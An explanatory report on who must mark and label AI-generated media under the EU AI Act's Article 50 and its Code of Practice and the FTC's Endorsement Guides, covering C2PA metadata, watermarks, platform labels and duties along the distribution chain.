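# Who must disclose AI-generated content: how duties are split between AI providers and distributors

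## The path from AI generator to viewer, and what can be disclosed along it

Disclosure of AI-generated content means telling people that AI made or altered an image, video, sound or text. This can be done with a mark or a label. A mark is a machine-readable signal, in or attached to a file, that a person normally cannot detect. A label is a notice that a person can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" beneath a video. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four social networks, lists the EU, China and California among the jurisdictions that now require marking or disclosure.

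Several companies and people handle a synthetic video before anyone watches it, and each can disclose some things but not others. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, the legal researcher Sekwenz (2026) describes labelling as a way of distributing responsibility among AI providers, deployers, platforms, uploaders and recipients. "Provider" and "deployer" are terms from the EU's AI Act. Roughly, the provider offers the generating system under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it, except for private non-professional use. The Act's disclosure duties, set out in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, and the last grace period for marking ended on 2 December. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, approaches the same video as a matter of advertising, and the platforms have their own rules. Dividing the work this way raises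 three questions: who is responsible at each step, whether a disclosure lasts as the content moves on, and whether viewers notice it.

### One video, from model to viewer

Suppose a company that sells a sleep supplement wants a thirty-second video of an AI-generated woman in her kitchen describing how well she sleeps these days.

The chain starts with the model maker, the company that trained the underlying video model. It can build a watermark into everything the model produces, but if it licenses the model to other firms, it may never see this particular video or learn who asked for it. Article 50 does not explicitly cover models as such. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only encourage model makers to add marks, partly because this makes compliance easier for the companies that build on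 their models.

The provider is often a different company, the one whose app or website the user opens. It receives the prompt and returns the file, so it knows that the output is synthetic and can record this in the file before anyone else handles it. It does not know what the video is for, because a request for a woman talking about sleep could be meant for an advertisement, a short film or a training clip for pharmacists. Most large providers mark their output. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten popular tools in September 2026, and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them. The other two came from Luma and had only a visible watermark. Google's Gemini applied four kinds of signal.

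The user knows the rest, namely that nobody in the video ever took the supplement and that a seller is behind it. The user can say so in the caption, tick the platform's box for AI content, and declare the video an advertisement. "The user" may be more than one party. If the supplement company hires an agency, the agency knows which shots are synthetic and the company may not, while the company knows what it paid the account that posts the video. On the European Commission's reading, a company that merely commissions an advertisement, with no say over whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. The user may also cut in real footage of the bottle, add music and export a new file, and the provider's mark may not survive these edits.

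The first platform receives the file and whatever the uploader chose to declare. It has not seen the prompt, and it knows about payments only when they pass through its own advertising system. But it controls how the video is displayed, and nobody earlier in the chain can put a notice beside the video in the feed unless the platform provides a place for one. The party that knows most about the video therefore has little control over how it appears, while the platform has to rely on what others tell it or what its software can find.

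Then somebody saves the video, or records it off a phone, and posts the copy elsewhere. The reposter has seen only what the first platform displayed. If there was no label, the reposter may believe the woman and her kitchen are real, and so has nothing to disclose. The second platform treats the copy as a new upload. It comes from someone who knows less than the first uploader did, and the file often has fewer marks left in it.

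Viewers can rely only on what appears on their screen. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, observes in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that companies that make and distribute media can read far more of a file's provenance metadata (the stored record of where it came from and how it was edited) than audiences typically can.

### Origin is one disclosure, payment another

An "AI-generated" label indicates how a video was made, while "ad" or "paid partnership" indicates why someone published it. An artist's synthetic landscape needs only the AI label, and a video of a real athlete, filmed with an ordinary camera, who is paid to praise a shoe needs only the ad label. The supplement video needs both, because a viewer who reads only "AI-generated" does not learn that the seller paid for the testimonial, and a viewer who reads only "ad" may still think that a real customer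 slept better. The FTC calls a link between endorser and seller, such as payment, a "material connection" if it could affect how much weight people give the endorsement.

The technical standards deal with origin. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, maintains a widely used list of terms for how a piece of media was made. When IPTC expanded the list to cover AI, it left out the word "deepfake" because the terms describe how someone made the media, not what they intended. The list has no term for payment either. Anyone could in principle define a machine-readable statement of sponsorship, but it would depend on the honesty of the people who made the deal, since software can't detect a payment by analyzing the media. Disclosure of payment therefore has to start with a person who knows about it, whereas a machine can start the disclosure of origin at the moment of generation, without the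 cooperation of anyone further down the chain.

### How the marks work

The simplest mark is a word in a media file's metadata, which also holds details such as the date, the camera model and the photographer's name. IPTC's "digital source type" field takes its value from a fixed list, and IPTC recommends that image generators enter *trainedAlgorithmicMedia*. IPTC's *Media Topic NewsCodes as of 2024-09-17* (2024) makes more distinctions than most labels do. It defines separate values for "Created using Generative AI", "Edited using Generative AI", composites with at least one synthetic element, and sharpening or noise reduction that leaves the main content alone. A platform that reads the field can therefore tell a picture of an invented woman from a retouched photo of a real one, provided that the software that created or edited the file entered the right value. But anyone can change or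 delete an ordinary metadata field without leaving a trace.

A digital signature deals with the changing, though not with the deleting. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes a standard for signed provenance metadata; the public name for the resulting records is Content Credentials. C2PA sets out the procedure in its own explainer:

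1. The generating tool compiles statements about the file: when it came into being, which software made it, what edits followed and, through the same digital source type field, whether AI did the work.
2. The tool computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone alters the content.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key, and usually embeds the whole package, the manifest, in the file.
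4. Later on, checking software recomputes the hash and tests the signature against the matching public key. It also looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones.

If everything agrees, the person checking has good reason to think that the statements come from that signer and that the picture has not changed since it was signed. This does not show that the statements are true. The software also does not examine the picture for signs of AI. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) stresses that it only extracts what the creator or publisher put there.

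The characteristic weakness of C2PA metadata is that it can be removed. IPTC calls it "removable by design", because many legitimate tools discard metadata and forcing them to keep it might break them. IPTC and C2PA differ slightly on how viewers should treat a file with no credentials. IPTC hopes that the absence of credentials will eventually be enough to warn viewers. C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust such files, and cautions against assuming anything from absence alone. For now, that caution is the better guide, because metadata is routinely removed on upload from genuine photographs as much as from synthetic ones. The World Privacy Forum reports an implementer's view that this removal is the main obstacle to the whole scheme.

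The signature can also mislead. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the standard, describes how a researcher got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. This kind of attack helps a forger pass off synthetic work as a photograph. Deletion is the more immediate risk to the mark that an honest provider puts on the supplement video.

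An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. An encoder changes the values of pixels or sound samples by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching decoder can find. The pattern may hold little more than a reference number. The watermark can survive cropping, colour changes and screenshots, all of which can remove a file's metadata. Google's SynthID works this way, and OpenAI has adopted it as well. A watermark can also help recover lost signed metadata. If an online database holds a copy of the manifest, the reference number can be used to find it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, recommend this pairing as a way to get reliable results (they work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, though they are frank about the limits of each method). Detecting an invisible watermark is probabilistic and requires the right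 decoder, which owners tend to guard because a published algorithm is easy to reverse-engineer. Skilled attackers can also remove the watermark.

A visible watermark is a logo or a line of text inside the picture. Strictly, it is a label that travels with the content, since a person can read it without software. It remains visible when someone reposts the content as a screen recording. But a novice can remove it, or paste a fake one onto a genuine photograph. Young and colleagues point to tools that spread across the web in October 2025 for removing watermarks from videos made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator.

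Text is harder to mark than any of these. Copying a paragraph out of a document leaves the document's metadata behind, and paraphrasing can make a watermark in the word choice undetectable. A watermark is hard to detect in a short passage even when nobody has tried to remove it, because short passages contain too little text for reliable detection.

### How a mark becomes a label

Of the methods described in the last few paragraphs, only the visible watermark reaches the viewer unaided. The supplement video's mark leads to a label only if five conditions are met. First, the provider writes the mark. Second, the mark survives until the user uploads the finished edit. Third, the platform's software looks for that kind of mark and can decode it. Fourth, the platform's policy is to label videos in which it finds one. Fifth, its app shows the label where people look. The provider controls the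 first step, and the platform controls the last three.

TikTok checks uploads for C2PA metadata and automatically labels a video if the metadata declares AI generation. LinkedIn reads the same metadata but displays a small "cr" pin on the image, which opens a panel naming the tool and the signer. The pin signifies valid credentials, which a camera photograph can also have, so a viewer has to click to find out whether AI was involved. The image LinkedIn serves no longer contains the metadata, so a viewer who saves it cannot check it independently. IPTC notes that on most other sites, people see Content Credentials only if they have installed a browser plug-in.

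EU rules cover part of the gap by requiring providers that mark their output to also make a means of detection available. The European Commission's view is that marking alone does not comply. Detection tools help journalists, researchers and platforms, who have reasons to check. They help someone scrolling through an app much less, because that person has no particular reason to suspect that, say, a woman in a kitchen is AI-generated, and would have to leave the app to find out.

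A platform can also label unmarked content if the user ticks the AI box at upload. This works whether the mark was lost along the way or the tool never added one. But the user must know about the box and be willing to tick it, and a seller who has invented a customer, for example, has a reason not to.

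## EU AI Act Article 50: providers mark, deployers label

The EU's AI Act gives the mark and the label to different parties. Under Article 50(2), the provider puts a machine-readable mark in whatever its system generates. Under Article 50(4), the deployer tells people, in a form they can see or hear, that an image, video or recording is a deepfake, or that AI wrote certain texts on public affairs. A platform that only carries other people's content has neither duty. (Article 50 also has rules for chatbots, whose providers must make sure people know they are talking to AI, and for systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric traits.)

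Three documents cover these duties, but only the Act is law. The European Commission's guidelines are its non-binding interpretation of the Act, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can sign.

The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July 2026, only thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready and said the guidelines would not apply before then. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), was last updated on 5 November and now lists the guidelines as adopted, with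 23 language versions. Companies therefore spent the first months working from guidelines whose content was settled but which had no formal status.

### What providers must do

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or AI-altered. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only as far as the technology allows. Providers may take account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

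The Act does not define the four adjectives. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drafted, gives each a working meaning:

- Effective: people can get a detection result and understand it.
- Reliable: the detector recognises the system's own output and rarely flags anything else, whatever the length, size or subject of the content.
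- Robust: the detector still finds the mark after compression, cropping, a screenshot or a deliberate attempt to remove it.
- Interoperable: people can check content whichever company's generator and marking technique produced it.

The Code calls for low error rates but sets no numerical threshold. No recognised benchmark exists yet, so providers test their marks against their own benchmarks, and the authorities can review the results.

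Under the feasibility clause, a provider is not necessarily in breach if a skilled attacker can remove its watermark and nobody knows how to build a better one at reasonable cost. The provider of an image generator would find it much harder to defend adding no mark at all when most of its competitors add one.

A company becomes a provider by putting its name on a system, even if another firm built it or the public can use it for free. A company outside the EU is also covered if people use its system's output in the EU, although the Commission makes an exception for incidental or unforeseeable use of systems that are not on the EU market. A company that modifies another firm's generator, for example with new training data, and offers the result under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. The first firm remains responsible for the original.

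Article 50 does not cover models as such, so the provider of a product built on someone else's model must mark the product's output. The provider may use the model maker's built-in watermark or buy marking technology from a specialist, but it remains responsible to the authorities if the marking fails.

Some AI output needs no mark. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, lists source code, short sequences of numbers or letters, data that passes only between machines, and material that stays inside a closed production process such as film-making, unless it is the final output. A narrow exemption also covers some business and industrial uses. The Act itself exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines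 on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as examples, so an unmarked document may have lawfully passed through an AI system.

### What deployers must label

The labelling duty is much narrower than the marking duty. Deployers must label images, audio and video only if the content is a deepfake. For example, the provider must mark an AI drawing of a dragon, but the deployer doesn't have to label it, because nobody would mistake it for a record of something real.

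The European Commission splits the definition of a deepfake into three conditions, all of which must be met: (1) the content closely resembles its subject; (2) the subject is a person, object, place, entity or event that exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed; and (3) the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

The condition about existence is broader than the everyday meaning of "deepfake", which usually suggests a celebrity's face on someone else's body. *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, a comparison of the final text with the draft by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, reports that the final guidelines also cover realistic human avatars. A realistic avatar of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, even if it resembles nobody in particular.

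False appearance is harder to judge because it depends on context. Deployers may consider how close the resemblance is, what message the content conveys, where it will appear, who is likely to see it and what those people expect. AI-generated scenery is unlikely to count as a false appearance in a film, because cinema audiences do not expect the backgrounds to be real, but it might well count in a hotel's online brochure. The European Outdoor Group reads the final text as requiring deployers to consider children, older people and others with little knowledge of AI, as well as the average viewer.

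When deployers must label content, they cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark, because people must be able to perceive and understand the disclosure without special tools and without doing anything to find it. Article 50(5) also requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, meet accessibility rules, and reach people "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". A disclosure in the comments, or on a page that opens only when the viewer taps an icon, comes too late.

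A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose that the work contains such content, but in a way that does not spoil its display or enjoyment. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest opening or closing credits, an exhibition leaflet or the entrance ticket. Closing credits are an odd suggestion, since the same passage of the Code requires disclosure by the time of first exposure, and closing credits come after the audience has seen the film.

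FESI, the federation of the European sporting goods industry, thinks this lighter rule may cover marketing built around fictional worlds or clearly imaginative scenes, according to the European Outdoor Group page. It thinks commercial purpose alone does not remove the duty to disclose when viewers could reasonably take the content as authentic. It also complains that the guidelines leave the treatment of marketing content partly unresolved. FESI is an interested party, but its reading is not self-serving, since it accepts that realistic advertisements need a label.

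The duty covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission counts politics, public services, justice, security, health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic, scientific or cultural developments that may be a subject of public debate as such matters. The duty does not cover an AI-written novel or a private email.

Most professional publishers, however, can avoid the text label. They don't need it if either a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and somebody also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For a review to count, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the text's claims, so a spell-check is not enough. For editorial control to count, the editor must have real authority to change or reject the text. The European Commission describes editorial responsibility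 as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

Readers have little way to tell whether a publisher has met these conditions. An unlabelled article may be a journalist's own work, AI text that an editor checked line by line, or AI text that an editor barely looked at. Under the Code, media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must adopt a review policy, name a person or company with editorial responsibility and publish contact details. They do not have to document the review of any individual text, which spares them paperwork but leaves investigators less to examine.

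Both labelling duties have an exception for uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime.

### Private users, platforms and reposters

Whether someone is a deployer depends on their authority over the use of the AI system. In its guidelines, the European Commission explains authority as responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, which does not require technical control. When an advertising agency generates a video, the agency is the deployer, whether the work is done by an animator on its staff or a freelancer under its control.

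A company that builds its own generator and uses it to make deepfakes is both a provider and a deployer, so it must both mark the deepfakes and label them.

Someone who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. The Commission applies this exemption even to a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The exemption applies regardless of how many people see the content. Someone who regularly gains an economic benefit from the activity, or does it as part of a business or freelance occupation, is acting professionally and must label. A teenager's fake video of a politician could therefore reach millions of people without anyone having a duty under the AI Act to label it, while a small bakery must label a realistic AI video of a customer. The provider's duty to mark is the same in both cases.

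Hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters are not deployers when they only transmit content that others made. The Commission describes them as acting "without being responsible and liable under the AI Act" and says they are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks. A company's status depends on its role in each case, so a broadcaster that generates a deepfake for its own programme is a deployer, and a social network that offers an image generator is that generator's provider. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

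The same reasoning covers people who repost a file, because they have not used an AI system to make or alter it. According to the Commission, even a business that shares someone else's deepfake is not a deployer if it had no authority over the use of AI, so the result does not depend on the personal-use exemption.

To compensate for this, the guidelines say that the original deployer in a complex distribution chain should take proportionate measures to make sure that its label appears clearly to "the targeted and foreseeable audience at the point of first exposure". The Commission suggests contract terms with distributing partners, and settings that control how an interface displays the content. For example, an advertiser can require a television channel to keep the label on screen. It has no contract with a stranger who records the advertisement and posts it elsewhere, but it does not have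 to plan for every such copy, because the duty covers only the foreseeable audience.

Foreseeability also limits the duty for deployers outside the EU. They must label content if they direct or authorise its distribution in the EU, and posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet is enough to trigger this duty. They have no duty if the content reaches EU audiences through channels they could not foresee and do not control.

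### What the Code of Practice adds for marks and detectors

The Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026, after nine months of work and three rounds of consultation. Section 1 is for providers and Section 2 for deployers, and a company signs whichever applies to it. Signatories must carry out measures worded with "will", while those worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

Providers' main duty is to mark most content with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that both are needed because no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements. Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of their outputs (compact descriptions that software can match against a copy), but these are not enough on their own. A provider may use a single technique instead if it can prove that the technique works as well as the two marks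 together.

For signatories, the marks and labels depend on the type of content. The labels apply only to deepfakes and to public-interest text that nobody has reviewed and taken responsibility for. Label placement is more flexible for artistic works.

| Content | Provider's marks | Deployer's label, where one is due |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark | On the image, for example in the top right corner |
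| Video | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark | At the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals |
| Audio | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark | A short spoken disclaimer at the start, with reminders where appropriate; also a visual label if there is a screen |
| Text in a file such as a PDF | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark | For example above the text or near the headline |
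| Plain text of 200 tokens or more | Watermark only | For example above the text or near the headline |
| Plain text under 200 tokens | None | As above; a nearby notice may do for single words or brief phrases |

A token is a word or part of a word, so 200 tokens is roughly a long paragraph. Many AI-written social media posts and product reviews are shorter and will have no mark.

Signatories must also provide a detector, normally free, for every kind of mark they use. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers always have free and unlimited access. As far as technically feasible, the result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. The provider must delete the submitted content as soon as the check is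 over.

Plain text is an exception: signatories may restrict its watermark detectors to verified experts, because the detectors can give misleading results. Someone who wants to know whether a paragraph in a chat message is AI-generated may therefore have no official way to check. Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in content without relying on any mark, is optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's standards.

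Interoperability is the weakest part of the system so far. Apart from signed metadata, there is no common standard, so a journalist with an unidentified video might have to try one company's watermark detector after another. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can adopt a common interface that sends a query to the right detectors, add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content that indicates which detector to use, join a shared detection service, or use another solution that works comparably well. The Act's own interoperability requirement has no such later date, so the Code in effect treats interoperable watermark detection as not yet feasible.

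### Keeping marks on the file

The Code addresses the removal of marks mainly where a provider has some control. If a user uploads a marked picture to a signatory's generator to edit it, the signatory must make best efforts to keep the existing metadata marks. Signatories must also prohibit users, in their terms or documentation, from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks, though providers of open-source systems need only alert users to good practice. Signatories must not sell or promote tools whose purpose is to defeat the marks. Legitimate processing, such as security research, remains possible.

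The Code only encourages platforms to keep marks on content, even if they have signed it. Meta, for example, has committed to make best efforts to keep the marks on pictures that people feed into its image generator, but as the operator of Instagram it is "encouraged" to keep the marks on pictures that people post. The Code cannot require more of Instagram because it cannot add to the Act's duties, and the Act gives platforms no duties in that role.

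### The label and the EU icon

A visual label under the Code must have the capital letters "AI" as its main element, or the equivalent acronym where national language law rules out English. Deployers may use the free EU icon or design their own. The icon comes with the word "generated", with "modified", or with neither. Bontcheva and colleagues report that people in user tests in several member states noticed and understood the versions with words significantly better. They give no figures, and the full study was not yet out when they published the Code. The Code encourages adding a word, but the letters alone are enough to comply.

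People must be able to notice the label at once, without clicking, and it must stay visible for long enough. The Code also calls for the label to be embedded in the content, but accepts an equivalent, such as an overlay that the app displays on top of the picture. The two look the same to the first viewer, but when someone saves the file, the embedded label stays in the picture and the overlay is lost. The Code does consider copying, since it mentions screenshots and clips as reasons to repeat the label during a video. Yet a deployer that relies on an overlay can comply if it makes its best effort to take the distribution chain into account.

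Providers can help deployers label content by building a labelling button into the generator, and platforms can help by offering a suitable label at upload. Both measures are optional, and the deployer remains responsible for the label with or without them.

### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the provider section and 219 signed the deployer section, so 56 signed both. Most of the best-known AI companies signed the provider section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image-model company Black Forest Labs and the avatar company Synthesia also signed it.

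The list of signatories does not include xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, TikTok or Luma, whose two test files had no machine-readable mark in the September audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Companies missing from the list may still mark their output. Adobe is on the steering committee of C2PA, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple among the companies that Google has partnered with on trust across platforms. The duty to mark also applies to non-signatories.

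The deployer section has more signatories, 219, but they are a very small share of the EU businesses that could publish a deepfake. Nearly all deployers will have to work out for themselves how to comply. The signatories include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the energy company Iberdrola, the advertising group Dentsu, several offices of the agency McCann, some Lithuanian and Greek news sites, and the European Court of Auditors. Many of the others are small consultancies and studios. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed only as providers.

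Google and Meta present the Code as a continuation of their existing work. Massin, Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, points to the company's SynthID watermark and its work on the C2PA standard. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) cites Meta's labelling of AI content since February 2024 and a research demo of a tool for detecting images made with Meta AI. Both companies have an obvious interest in claiming continuity, but their statements suggest that the newer parts of the Code, such as making detectors work together, will be the harder ones for them.

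The Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", although the European Commission's page for signatories calls the Code a legally certain way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance". The Code's wording is the safer guide, because a company that promises to take certain measures can fail to take them or take them badly. An authority can still find that a signatory's watermark is too fragile or that its labels are too small to read.

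Signing the Code makes inspections more predictable for a company. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed the Code as adequate. On an explanatory page also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Commission promises that enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. Companies that have not signed must show compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, will review the Code at least every two years.

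### Dates, fines and enforcement

From 2 August 2026, deployers had to meet their labelling duty, and providers of generators new to the EU market had to mark their output. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking and detection duty. The missing marks in Luma's files in September were therefore not in themselves a breach if the system was on the market before 2 August.

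Deployers had no grace period, so a company that published a deepfake in October had to label it even if the generator had not marked the file. Content from before 2 August needs no label, although the Commission encourages deployers to add one where possible.

Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and authorities can take a smaller company's size into account. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office is responsible instead when one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the AI system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore oversee Google's Gemini app, while a national authority would normally oversee a start-up's video app that runs on a licensed model. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own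 institutions.

The enforcement powers also took effect on 2 August, so in early December 2026 the authorities have only four months of labelling to judge, and a few days of compulsory marking for the older generators. They have not yet had time to establish how fragile a watermark or how small a label the law allows.

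## FTC endorsement guidance: advertisers, endorsers and intermediaries

The FTC's Endorsement Guides apply to content used to sell something, whereas Article 50 applies to content based on how it was made. The Guides require advertisers and endorsers to disclose the commercial tie between them, whether the endorser is an ordinary person, a celebrity or a computer-generated avatar. The use of AI matters only where hiding it would mislead buyers, as when an advertiser presents an invented customer as a real one.

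### An interpretation of the ban on deception

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (16 CFR Part 255), but they are not regulations. They explain how the FTC interprets section 5 of the FTC Act, the general federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC last revised them in July 2023, and that text was still in force in June 2026.

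The FTC must prove that conduct violated section 5, because departing from the Guides is not in itself illegal. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the agency's chairman in 2025, summarised what courts require for deception in a dissent printed in the Federal Register (2024). There must be a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC does not have to show that any consumer was actually misled.

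FTC staff explain in answers to common questions that a case can end in an order requiring the defendant to refund consumers and follow certain rules in future. Civil penalties are possible if the defendant had already received a formal notice about unlawful endorsement practices. The FTC has no jurisdiction over political advertisements, so the Guides do not cover one in which a synthetic voter praises a candidate.

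### Who counts as an endorser

An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to see as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. It can be scripted or even wordless. For example, a famous golfer who silently hits a particular brand of ball in a commercial endorses the ball. But an unknown announcer who praises a painkiller on the manufacturer's behalf is not an endorser, because nobody thinks the praise is the announcer's own view. An obviously fictional scene of two shoppers discussing detergent is not an endorsement either.

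Since 2023, the FTC's definition of an endorser has included a party that only appears to be an individual, group or institution, so the endorser does not have to exist. In the notice adopting the change, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the FTC responded to a commenter who thought the wording ambiguous and wanted it to name virtual influencers. The FTC said the wording was clear and deliberately broader, since it also covers the writers of fake reviews and organisations that do not exist. An advertiser therefore can't argue that an AI-generated person endorses nothing because it has no opinions.

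Whether an avatar is an endorser depends partly on what it appears to be doing. An avatar that lists a mattress's features and price as the company's presenter is probably not an endorser, but the same avatar is one if it says that its back stopped hurting after a week. Under Article 50, the deployer might well have to label both videos, since a realistic avatar can be a deepfake whatever it says.

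### Disclosing the commercial tie

The FTC expects a material connection between an endorser and a seller to be disclosed when a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect the connection. Payment is the usual example, but free or discounted products, a job, a family relationship, early access to a product or the chance to appear on television can also count. FTC staff apply the same reasoning to authors who agree to review each other's books, although neither pays the other.

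Whether endorsers must disclose that they are paid can depend on the setting. A film star who praises the taste of a food in a television commercial doesn't need to, because viewers assume that the star is being paid. But a tennis player with a contract to promote an eye clinic must disclose it when praising the clinic on a talk show or in a social media post, because viewers may think the player is just a grateful patient.

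The disclosure does not have to include the amount, but it must not mislead about the kind of benefit. Someone who received a free 99-cent app and $50 for reviewing it cannot mention only the app.

The person who runs an avatar can receive money or a free mattress, even though the avatar itself cannot. If the seller runs it, the seller's control is itself the connection viewers would want to know about. The Guides contain close parallels, including an employee of a robot manufacturer who promotes the company's products on a discussion board, and a trampoline maker whose review website seems to belong to an independent institute.

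### When AI origin matters

Nothing in the Guides requires an advertiser to disclose AI as such. A generated kitchen behind a real and satisfied customer needs no notice, and neither does a computer-generated dragon that sells breakfast cereal. The production method becomes relevant through three older principles about honesty:

- An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and anyone whom the advertisement presents as a user of the product must really use it.
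- An advertisement that presents people as actual consumers should show and record actual consumers, or disclose clearly that they are not.
- A picture of someone other than the endorser is deceptive if it misrepresents something about the endorser that matters to buyers.

A testimonial from an invented customer breaches the principle that endorsements must reflect honest experience. Disclosing the payment would not fix this, because nobody had the experience.

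The principle about pictures allows more use of AI. The FTC gives the example of an acne treatment whose website has truthful testimonials but stock photos of people with near-perfect skin. The photos are deceptive because they exaggerate the results. A generated face with similar skin would be deceptive for the same reason. But if the maker of an accounting program puts a generated face beside a genuine testimonial, with the customer's permission, the face probably misrepresents nothing that matters to buyers, and the company can leave it unlabelled.

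An "AI-generated" label does not necessarily cure a deceptive testimonial. Some viewers would conclude that the customer does not exist, while others might think that AI had only illustrated a real customer's story. The advertiser also needs evidence for what the testimonial claims about the product. The FTC tested advertisements with the disclaimer "Results not typical" and with a longer, stronger one, and neither did enough to stop people from thinking that the results were typical. That research concerned ordinary testimonials, but it is a reason to doubt that an "AI-generated" label would correct a false claim about weight loss.

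### "Clear and conspicuous"

A disclosure is clear and conspicuous if it is difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. The FTC looks at the size, contrast, position and duration of a visual disclosure, and at the volume and speed of a spoken one. A visual claim needs at least a visual disclosure, an audible claim needs at least an audible one, and a claim that is both needs both. Online, including on social media, the disclosure should be unavoidable. It should also suit the people the advertisement targets, so an advertisement in a foreign language needs a disclosure in that language.

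This standard resembles the AI Act's requirement that people can perceive a label without doing anything to find it. FTC staff are more specific about where a disclosure fails:

- on an influencer's profile page or in the comments;
- behind a link marked "more";
- in TikTok's small text description, which is very unlikely to be enough;
- only in the description under a YouTube video;
- only at the start of a long live stream, since viewers join at any time.

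"Ad" or "#ad" at the beginning of a post is likely to work. "Thank you" and "#ambassador" do not make the tie clear.

Many platforms offer a built-in tool that adds a notice such as "paid partnership". Staff welcome these tools but advise influencers not to rely on them. In one example in the Guides, a tool's notice is inadequate because it appears in small white text on a light background, among other words, in a post that lasts five seconds. The words "paid content" alone may also be inadequate if a video mentions several products and viewers can't tell which company paid. Staff say responsibility "rests with the influencer and the brand – not the platform". An influencer who uses the tool correctly can therefore still be liable if the platform makes the notice hard to read. Platforms' AI labels don't replace a payment disclosure because they don't show whether anyone paid for the post.

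### Advertisers, endorsers and agencies

The advertiser has the broadest responsibility. It can be liable for misleading or unsupported claims made through an endorsement, and for undisclosed ties to the endorser, even when the endorser is not liable. In one of the FTC's examples, a drug company shows a dermatologist a sound study of an acne treatment but withholds a better one that found no benefit. The dermatologist, who had no reason to suspect that a study had been withheld, is not liable for calling the product "clinically proven", but the company is.

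An advertiser can reduce its legal risk by instructing its endorsers, monitoring what they post and correcting failures. These steps are not a safe harbour, but FTC staff think they would be unlikely to bring a case over one rogue influencer if the company has a reasonable programme. Companies that cannot monitor short-lived posts should approve them in advance. An advertiser remains responsible even if it hires a public relations firm to run the campaign.

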